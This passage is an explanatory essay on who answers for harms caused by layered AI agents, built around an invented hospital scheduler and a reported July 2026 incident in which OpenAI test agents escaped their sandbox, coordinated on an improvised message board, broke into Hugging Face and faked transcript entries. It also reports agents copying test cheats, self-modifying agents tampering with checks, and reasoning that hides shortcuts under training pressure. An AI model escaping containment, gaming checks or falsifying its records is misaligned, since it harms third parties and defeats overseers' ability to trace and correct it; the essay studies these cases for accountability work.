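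Moral responsibility need not be divided into shares either. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two assassins shoot the same person at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal, each is fully, but not solely, responsible for the death. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility can also add up to more than 1.

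Kiener thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. In Kiener's view, people must answer for a harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault and could not have foreseen it. A lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation, and it would be callous to walk away. Similarly, the engineers, testers and users who contributed to an AI accident would all have to answer for it. Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive, and other philosophers deny that the blameless driver is answerable. Even if Kiener is right, many people might have to answer for an accident without any of them being to blame.

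### How the theorem's authors reply

Tibebu and Shemtaga consider what would happen if society required people to assign only part of the responsibility. If assigning half were enough, the threshold for a loop of three would rise from 0.67 to about 0.83, and a system with a compound autonomy of 0.8 would become governable. They do not recommend this, because they think leaving responsibility unassigned is a failure of governance. They add that the law rejects partial allocation and give joint liability as an example, but joint liability is incompatible with shares that add up to 1.

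They also accept that the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if responsibility belongs to groups and only the group as a whole needs to have contributed to the outcome. They say the theorem shows when group responsibility becomes necessary. So even on their account, the theorem does not rule out a court holding the hospital responsible as an organisation.

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim only that better audits and explanations cannot remove the impossibility while the machines' autonomy stays the same. Showing the manager what the agents believe lowers the agents' epistemic autonomy by definition, and Tibebu and Shemtaga agree that this can bring a system below the threshold. An audit trail that people read only after the death would not help in this way, because it cannot change what anyone foresaw.

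The paper lists several other limits. Its model assumes that each loop settles into a single stable pattern and that the connections between participants stay fixed during the analysis. Nobody has yet measured the autonomy scores in real systems.

Some of the paper's practical advice is sound without the theorem, such as preventing AI agents from adapting to a reviewer's responses while the reviewer is still deciding. If the hospital did this, the duty manager would at least be judging a list that didn't change during the review. The paper is also right that a strict enough limit on individual blame can leave some harm unaccounted for. This was already true of the organisations Thompson wrote about.

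### Voids among people

Philosophers call an outcome a "responsibility void" when no individual is responsible for it. In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), Braham and van Hees study when these voids arise among people who are capable of acting responsibly. In their account, such a person is responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. For example, someone who drops a brick is fully responsible for the result, whatever the size of the risk, because they could have kept hold of the brick.

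Responsibility voids can occur even without machines. Two friends agree to meet but forget to choose a place. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Neither has any reason to think the other place is a better choice, so neither is responsible for the failure to meet. Arguably, though, they are responsible for not agreeing on a place earlier. A hospital board may likewise be responsible if it could have prevented a failure that nobody could stop on the night it happened.

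*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) describes another well-known example, in which a three-member committee must decide whether to cut pay to fund safety measures. The committee votes separately on whether there is a danger, whether the measures would work and whether the staff could bear the cost. Each member votes no on a different question, so each question gets a two-to-one majority for yes and the cut goes ahead, although all three members oppose it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that none of them is responsible.

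In *Responsibility Voids* (2011), Braham and van Hees replied that any member could have voted insincerely to stop the cut. On their view, there is a void only if morality forbids insincere voting. They also described a second kind of void, which arises when everyone justifiably but falsely believes that an outcome won't happen. They considered both kinds unlikely in committees, but in the 2018 paper they admitted that this is less reassuring outside them. The hospital could easily have a void of the second kind, because the manager, the engineers and the board might all have had good evidence that the checking agent would stop any unsafe transfer.

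The 2018 paper proves that if a procedure never leaves a void, and everyone who bears any responsibility always bears it for the same features of the outcome, then one person must be able to dictate the result. Braham and van Hees prefer to let people be responsible for different features. In the hospital, the board might be responsible for the lack of a safety test and the manager for leaving the batch unread, with nobody responsible for every aspect of the death.

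Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, show that two agents making a decision can avoid sharing responsibility only if one of them decides alone. A larger group must in effect elect someone to decide. Making one person responsible for everything can be unfair to that person. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) therefore proposes that everyone should have a course of action guaranteed to keep them free of responsibility. It also proves that some plausible requirements for assigning responsibility cannot be satisfied together.

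### Arranging who controls what

Shared responsibility can be useful if it means that more than one participant could have prevented the harm. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, count an agent as responsible if it could have guaranteed, at some point beforehand, that no harm would occur, whatever the others did. In their example, three factories stand beside three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of the two lakes next to it, and the fish in a lake die if two factories dump waste there. If the factories choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee that all the fish survive, so by this definition none is responsible when some die.

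If the factories choose in turn, the last one can sometimes save the fish, but sometimes the first two have already made that impossible. The responsibility gap disappears if one company controls the second and third factories, because it can always respond safely to the first. The gap remains if one company controls the first and second factories instead. Whether there is a gap therefore depends on who controls which decisions, and people can change that before anything goes wrong.

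Mohsen and Naumov also show how to divide control so that every harm has at least two responsible agents, or any other chosen minimum. If any division of control achieves this, then a division among only that minimum number of agents does too, and a fast algorithm can find it. Their method also works when decisions can return to an earlier stage, so such loops do not by themselves create a gap in responsibility.

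The hospital could give both the duty manager and the checking agent the power to stop any unsafe transfer, and make the agent's vendor answer for the agent's failures. But Mohsen and Naumov's definition of responsibility covers only what someone could have done, not what they knew. Under it, the regional manager with 500 transfers an hour would be responsible for every unsafe one, because pressing "reject" would have stopped it, even though the manager fails the tests of time and information.

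## How opacity, self-modification and interaction break the record

If the manager and the vendor have the power to stop a transfer, it is clear who could have prevented the death, but investigators still have to find out what the agents did. Step 4 of the pessimistic argument is that layered AI systems make this impossible by destroying the trace. The trace can break in four ways.

Sometimes nobody recorded the event. The planning agent might have read a shared file at 01:55, for example, while the hospital's log covered only messages. In other cases, investigators might have a complete record but not understand it, or understand it but be unable to rerun the system to test their explanation. Even if they can do all of this, they might find no human author, because one model wrote the rule that moved the patient, another approved it, and no person read it.

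| What is missing | Usual cause | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the event | Agents influence one another through channels that nobody logs | Logging what agents read as well as what they send |
| An understanding of the record | The model is opaque | Written reasoning, tools that examine the model's internal activity, and experiments on it |
| The ability to repeat the run | Calculations vary, or someone overwrote the old version | Saved versions and inputs, and calculations done in a fixed order |
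| An author | Models change themselves or pick up behaviour from one another | A history of versions, and a person who agreed beforehand to answer for changes |

A record that nobody can understand today is still worth keeping, because better tools may make it readable later.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose the scheduler wrote that the patient in bed 9 had been stable for twelve hours and that an emergency patient would soon need the bed. This is better evidence of why it acted than an explanation it produced the next morning, because reasoning written beforehand can affect what the model does. But a model can rely on things it never writes down.

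Researchers test for this by giving a model information it could rely on and checking whether the model mentions that information. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are now old, but more recent evidence suggests training can make this problem worse.

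That evidence comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. In a small training run, separate from any model Google released, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions fairly reflect how many shortcuts the model took, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

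Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, though the evidence comes from a single small run. In the post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

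The family's lawyer should therefore ask the vendor whether it penalised the scheduler's reasoning during training. If it did, innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that the scheduler behaved properly. Reasoning that describes a shortcut is still useful, since the penalty would have discouraged the scheduler from writing it. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so investigators should read the reasoning if they have it.

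Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) introduced CoTControl, a test that asks a model to solve problems while following instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. A low score is reassuring, because a model that cannot control its reasoning would find it hard to leave out something incriminating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its reasoning better than any other current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. A high score is a reason to trust a model's written reasoning less, though it does not show that the model hides anything.

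Investigators can test the scheduler's stated reason by giving it the same case with worse observations, so that the patient is no longer stable. If the scheduler still orders the transfer and still writes that the patient is stable, its stated reason was probably not the real one.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tools examine the numbers a model calculates on the way to its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model said it had carried the one, but the tracing showed that it had used a different method. The researchers reported that their tools gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

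A probe is a simpler tool that tests for one particular kind of information. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used one to study why AI agents copy one another's cheating on programming tasks. The probe measured activity inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on a scale where 0 was the level when the model worked alone and 1 was the level when it had been told that cheating was permitted. The score averaged 0.49 when the model could see a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, and 0.35 when it could see the same cheat without the label.

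This suggests that the model treated the label partly as permission. The evidence is weak because the margins of error overlap and because a probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model acted on it. Researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the behaviour changes too to establish that the model used the information.

To do any of this, the hospital's investigators would need access to the inside of the scheduler's model, which its vendor controls. A court would also need an expert to explain the results, and the vendor's staff would probably know the model best. For now, a coroner would learn more from an experiment that changed the patient's observations than from a map of the scheduler's internal activity.

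### Running it again

Experiments like this require running the scheduler again, which is difficult because the same prompt can produce different outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each choice. Outputs often differ even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token and should therefore produce the same output every time.

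The reason is rounding. A model works out how likely each token is by adding long lists of numbers, and computers round the total as they go. A computer that kept only three significant figures would calculate 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000 if it added from left to right, but as 1,010 if it added the fours first. Real computers keep more figures, but the order still makes small differences. Companies process many customers' requests together, and the fastest software changes the order of the additions depending on how many requests there are. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may be different.

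Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

If two patients looked almost equally suitable for transfer, the number of other customers using the vendor's servers at 02:14 could have determined which one was transferred. This might be part of a true causal explanation, but it would be little use to the family.

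He and colleagues then rewrote the software so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers were identical. But the new software was slower. In a test on a smaller model, the first version took 55 seconds to do work that normally took 26, and an improved version took 42. A hospital that moves a few patients an hour would hardly notice the delay, but a vendor serving thousands of customers would need many more computers.

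The vendor also has to prepare for exact replay before anything goes wrong. Replay requires the same model, the same rules and the same inputs, including messages from other agents in the order they arrived. It may also require the same type of computer chip and, if the temperature was above 0, the random numbers the model used. If the vendor has retired the model, even a perfect log of its inputs is not enough for exact replay.

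Investigators often do not need to repeat the whole night. If the log contains every message the scheduler received, they can feed those messages to the scheduler without rerunning the other three agents. The scheduler also does not have to give the same answer every time. If it moves the patient in 970 of 1,000 runs with the old bed forecast, but in only 30 of 1,000 with an up-to-date forecast, the old forecast almost certainly affected the decision.

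The results would be harder to use if the scheduler moved the patient in only 20 of the 1,000 runs. Investigators would know that the transfer was unusual but not what caused it that night. They could examine the run that ended in a death only with an exact replay of the kind Audita assumes.

### A history of every version

When a system changes itself, investigators also need to know which version to run. A version history records what each version changed, which earlier version it came from and why a person or program kept it.

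*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. At each step, the system picks a version from an archive, has it edit its own code, tests the new version, and adds it to the archive if it still works. After 80 steps, the best version solved 50% of the problems on a test of fixing real software, up from 20% at the start. All the changes were to the code around the underlying language model, which stayed the same.

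The researchers could also use the archive to tell when an improvement was false. Some versions had reported running software tests that they never ran, and the researchers tried to get the system to fix this. A few later versions scored well by interfering with the check for false reports, despite instructions to leave it alone. The researchers discovered this by reading the changes each version had made, and someone with only the final version and its score would have mistaken the result for a success.

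This worked because people could read the changes. If a system changes itself by retraining its model, the difference between two versions may be billions of slightly altered numbers. People could still use the history to find when the behaviour began, but not what had changed to produce it.

In the hospital case, knowing when the dangerous rule appeared would help investigators a lot. Rule set 214 was in force when the scheduler moved the patient. Suppose the vendor kept all 214 rule sets, the first would have left the patient in intensive care, and the dangerous rule stayed in place once it appeared. Investigators could run the case through rule set 107. If it moved the patient, the rule appeared in the first half of the history, and if not, in the second. By halving the range each time, they would need eight runs to find the rule set that introduced the rule. They could then look up what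 tests the vendor had done the day that rule set was introduced.

Later systems require more complete histories. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) found that a version's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do, so the system it describes chooses which version to modify partly by the results of that version's descendants. A vendor that saved space by deleting its lowest-scoring versions might therefore delete an ancestor of the one in use. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that can also rewrite the procedure they use to improve themselves. If the scheduler had changed how it invented and tested its rules, the vendor would need to save each version of that procedure as well as the rules.

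### When one model writes a change and another approves it

Suppose the history shows that the scheduler wrote rule set 214 at 18:50, a second model approved it at 19:04, and the vendor's software put it into use a minute later without anyone reading it. Investigators would know where the rule came from, but the family would still have nobody to ask why it was adopted.

The second model may have been a good check. In one of Vaid's experiments, a model reviewed work by agents running the same model and approved only one of 172 cheats. But a reviewing model can't face consequences for its mistakes, so its approval doesn't give the rule an author who can be held accountable.

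AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google also reports that AI is automating parts of its AI research, but that people remain involved and research as a whole has not sped up significantly.

That figure leaves about 12% of changes with no human steering or contribution. It also does not measure how much control people had over the rest, since steering could mean rewriting half of a change or typing one sentence of instructions. A person who typed "reduce waiting times for beds" would have contributed to rule set 214 without knowing anything about the rule that moved the patient.

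Someone decided that the scheduler's rules could go into use with only another model's approval. That person did not write rule 214 but can explain why they thought the arrangement was safe, what the second model was supposed to check and who was meant to notice if it failed. Whoever chose the score that the scheduler optimizes should also have to answer questions. If the score rewarded free beds and did not count what happened to patients afterwards, a rule that moved patients too early was foreseeable.

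### Influence without a command

A complete history of the scheduler might not show where the rule came from if another agent gave it the idea. Vaid's main experiments show how an idea can spread between agents without any of them giving an order.

The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one test expected the wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task honestly. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, into teams with a shared file. The file contained each teammate's code from the previous round, labelled accepted if it had passed the tests and rejected otherwise. Of the agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that could see only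 honest work.

Those teams produced their own cheats, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how easy their problems were to cheat on. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the file. Planting one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A company's choice of model can greatly affect whether cheating spreads.

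The label strongly affected copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a note that auditors had since overturned the acceptance. In their written reasoning, agents often mentioned the acceptance as a reason to copy the cheat, but Vaid treats the label experiments as stronger evidence because written reasoning can leave out the real cause. Open encouragement had no such effect. When the cheating agent recommended its approach in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it did not.

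Catching a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. The reviewing model rejected all but one of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw them in the record still cheated. They may have learned a method that worked, even though the reviewer had rejected it.

Suppose an agent on another ward learns that re-saving an old blood pressure reading gives it a new timestamp, so it passes the rule against using observations more than an hour old. The hospital's software accepts the transfer and adds it to a shared list of successful ones. The planning agent reads the list and later re-saves an old reading for the patient in bed 9. The log would show the duty manager's request, the planning agent's proposal and every later step. The log could score full marks for Attribution Completeness without any record of the other ward, because the agent there never asked the planning agent to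 do anything.

Logging everything an agent reads, including any labels, would preserve the connection. Searching for copied text might not work, since in one of Vaid's experiments every agent that cheated wrote its own code. A log of a single task might also be too short to show what influenced the agent. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the record for the new problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one.

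Even a record of what each agent read may not show where a behaviour began. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, so an agent with a cheating neighbour might have started cheating on its own. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, which suggests the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

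Reruns can at least give the odds that the record caused an agent to cheat. For gpt-5.6-luna, 96 of every 100 agents cheated with one accepted cheat in the record, and 44 of every 100 cheated without it. At most 44 of the 96 would have cheated anyway, so the chance that any one of them cheated because of the record is at least 52 in 96, or 54%. For gpt-4.1, the same calculation gives at least 90%. A civil court that asks what is more likely than not could accept either figure, but 54% is far too low for a criminal conviction.

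### Harm that builds up over months

Some harms are hard to find in any log because no single entry looks wrong. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents can have effects that build up over weeks or months and that audits of individual interactions miss. Its examples include small biases that add up across a population and assistants that gradually narrow the choices their users make for themselves. To measure such a harm, investigators would have to compare the choices many people made with the choices they would have made without the system.

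Suppose the hospital reviews every new rule set and rejects any that shortens the average stay in intensive care by more than 5% compared with the previous set. The scheduler shortens stays by 2% each time. All its changes pass, and after 30 of them the average stay is 45% shorter. If the hospital had compared each rule set with the original instead, it would have rejected the third change.

It might still be impossible to connect the harm to particular patients. Suppose 2% of patients used to die after a transfer and 2.4% do now. Over 25,000 transfers, that is about 600 deaths instead of 500, which is very unlikely to be chance. If nothing else has changed and the new rules saved nobody who would otherwise have died, they caused about 100 deaths. With no other evidence about which deaths those were, each of the 600 families could show only a one in six chance that the rules had killed their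 relative. They would all lose under the usual civil standard, even though the hospital's figures showed that the scheduler had killed many people.

Hu and colleagues argue for this kind of monitoring but do not test it. In their experiments, they instead try to predict whether an agent will fail during a single task. The hospital example is also unusually easy to monitor, because hospitals already count deaths. It would be much harder to measure whether years of accepting the scheduler's proposals had made doctors worse at judging which patients could safely leave intensive care.

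### What usually survives

Despite these problems, the hospital still has the minutes, emails and test reports that could show whether the board was reckless. It also has its contract with the vendor, any complaints from nurses about unsafe transfers, and the settings that determine what each agent may do. Most of these records exist because people had to deal with one another before the agents could start work.

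Hu and colleagues accept that investigators can identify the responsible parties without a complete record of what the agents did. They propose listing every component with the person or company that developed, deployed or maintained it, though the list would not show how much each contributed. If some responsibility cannot be assigned to any of these parties, they would assign it to institutions that had the power to close this gap, for example by setting standards or monitoring the system, but did not.

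These records can be missing too. A small clinic might install an agent without any tests or minutes, and the operator of an agent on the open internet may be anonymous. An organisation that expects to be sued also has a reason to put less in writing. But a regulator can require a hospital to register its agents, their permissions and their test results before switching the agents on, and can check compliance before anyone is harmed. If the hospital cannot produce a safety test, investigators can ask the board why it let the scheduler run without one, even if they never learn why the scheduler chose the patient in bed 9.

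## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The hospital example is invented, and most of the evidence so far on tracing the actions of groups of agents comes from benchmarks and staged incidents. In July 2026, investigators had to trace agents' actions in a real attack. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, using a test called ExploitGym in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents running on those models escaped it, coordinated through a message board they had improvised on a shared internal service, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human ordered the attack. Each agent's instructions limited it to one specified weakness in the software it had to attack.

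### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. By then the company knew how the intruder had got in and which credentials it had touched, and had concluded that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. It had used its own AI tools to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, which it says would usually take days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the analysis because the log was full of attack commands. It then switched to a model that anyone can download and ran it on its own computers.

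Hugging Face did not know whose agents these were. It suggested, incorrectly, that they ran either on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or on a freely available model with no restrictions.

OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know that the agents had attacked another company. According to OpenAI's technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to discover that agents were attacking its own systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack,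 and had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. OpenAI realised a week after the attack had ended that the intruders were probably its own agents, and said so publicly on 21 July.

Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI from the server name, but the two companies made the connection easily once they compared information. This supports the earlier point that investigators need to be able to combine records held by different organisations.

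Hugging Face published a fuller account on 27 July, a technical timeline that covered roughly 17,600 actions over five days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI's technical report and an independent one by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, followed on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI made the connection. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible. Both companies also corrected their earlier statements. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that these changes were not a failure of public reporting, because a dated correction preserves what each company knew and when.

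### What METR could see

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

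To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. Allowing for gaps within transcripts, METR estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The first set of transcripts was much less complete. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, and METR could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack to their authors. A more thorough search by OpenAI traced six. METR told OpenAI that important events might be missing, and OpenAI invited the investigators back to study a larger set. They then learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. They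 also discovered only on this last visit that some agents had successfully faked parts of their transcripts. If METR had stopped after the second visit, it could have published a plausible account that missed both facts.

METR's main evidence of why the agents attacked was their written reasoning. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and were looking for a way to make a cheat pass as a real solution. METR had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in how the test was scored, and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. A log that recorded only who had delegated work to whom would therefore have left out many of the reasons agents joined, as it would have in Vaid's experiments on copied cheating.

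Written reasoning can leave out the real cause of an action, and METR did not check these classifications in detail. But the agents wrote openly about things that counted against them, often stating that their actions were outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, which may explain why the agents seemed unconcerned about who would read it.

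### Faked entries and AI investigators

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained faked entries that misrepresented what an agent had run or what results it had received. The agents were trying to fool an automated checker that they believed would read their transcripts, but OpenAI had never set one up. The fakes METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR cannot rule out subtler ones. Agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries, but METR found no case in which they succeeded.

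OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of faked entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may have been referring to different logs or attempts, but if not, its statement is too strong. Signing the transcripts would not have exposed the faked entries.

Some transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credit from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of them. In one case, an agent involved in the attack had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The AI analyst that reported this did not make clear that the submission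 was deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR says it cannot rule out that its AI analysts lied.

METR does not know why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. By 19 July agents had enough control over OpenAI's systems that they could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it the next day. METR thinks this unlikely but had no transcripts from that period to check. It also could not run the research model again, because OpenAI had deactivated it, so when investigators read that an agent had joined after seeing a message, they could not test whether it would have joined without the message.

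Even with these gaps, the incident is strong evidence against the claim in step 4 that layered AI systems destroy the trace. More than a thousand agents had acted without orders, and some had tampered with the evidence, yet three people with AI assistance could identify which agent started the message board and which one first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. But the investigation was easier because a single company ran all the agents, had kept records of their reasoning and was willing to share them. If an anonymous operator had run the agents, investigators might have had little more than Hugging Face's own log.

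### The decisions that came before

People at OpenAI made several choices that helped make the attack possible. The table applies the four tests of real control over a decision, using what OpenAI and METR have published.

| Decision | Information | Time | Authority | Workable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the models without the usual safeguards | Knew what the safeguards did, but underestimated the agents | Could plan ahead | Yes | Closer monitoring and stronger isolation |
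| Give many agents the same service and login | Knew the design, but not all the flaws in the software | Could plan ahead | Yes | Separate services and logins |
| Respond to unusual behaviour in late May | A team had seen the message board and forbidden internet access | Six weeks before the attack | Unknown | Investigate and warn others |
| Let a test continue on 27 June | Responders knew about the message board and the movement through the network | Unknown | Unknown | Pause the test |
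| Restart testing on 7 July | Leaders knew about a serious break-in, but not how much the message board mattered | Two days after finding the break-in | Yes | Keep testing paused |

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the safeguards. It wanted to know what the models could do at full strength, and filters that block cyberattacks would have hidden this. But it could have watched the agents more closely without affecting the result. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, it focused this kind of monitoring on its internal coding agents. OpenAI did not know about some of the software flaws the agents used, but a company testing how well agents break into computers can foresee that they might try to escape the computers they run on.

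The incident is harder to trace to a decision OpenAI made about training. OpenAI chose to train the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Its review after the incident found that training had also rewarded agents for probing systems they were supposed to leave alone. Nobody seems to have chosen to reward this probing, and OpenAI's report does not suggest that anyone had noticed how much it was increasing. The impossible tasks were also an accident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

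In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say in its report what the team did about it. On 27 June, responders to a security alert found that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through OpenAI's network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. This looks like the clearest missed opportunity, because people had recognised the behaviour and could have recommended a pause. They may not have known that agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before. It is unclear whether they could have stopped the test themselves. OpenAI now plans to clarify who can make that decision, which suggests that this was not obvious in June.

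Stopping that test might not have prevented the attack, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from tests that began on or after 7 July. The decision to restart testing has a much stronger causal link to the attack. Agents had overloaded the shared service on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, replaced it and fixed the flaw it had found, then resumed testing two days after that discovery. It says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not then understand the importance of the message board. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, but that information had not reached the people with the authority to act on it.

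### Cause, responsibility and fault

The published evidence shows how the agents found one another, why they targeted Hugging Face and what they did there. It is less clear how much each earlier decision contributed to the incident, because nobody has tested what would have happened if OpenAI had, for example, replaced the shared login but still restarted on 7 July.

It is also clear that OpenAI must answer for the attack. It built the models, ran the tests and chose the conditions, and it has accepted that the agents were its own. It says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A court or regulator would have to decide whether OpenAI was negligent or broke the law, which depends on what a careful company would have done with those signals in June.

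The public evidence is not enough to blame any individual. Neither report names the people who advised against stopping the test or approved the restart. The on-call staff's advice turned out badly, but judging them fairly would require knowing what the alert showed, how many other alerts they were handling and what instructions they had about agents that talk to one another. OpenAI may have these records. Without them, blaming whoever was on call could put that person in a moral crumple zone. The senior people who decided how warnings should reach the on-call staff may be more at fault.

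### What has followed

Much of the repair work has gone ahead without anyone deciding who was at fault. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected computers and replaced its credentials. OpenAI stopped training and using the research model, removed the shared service from its research environment and extended its monitoring of written reasoning. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert about it and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

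Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions in September and said that continuing to test after detecting the behaviour was reckless. Whether he is right depends on what OpenAI's staff understood at the time, which is the part of the incident with the least public evidence.

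Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the European Commission's AI Office has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Anthropic received a request because its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) adds that the Commission is examining an incident in May in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website.

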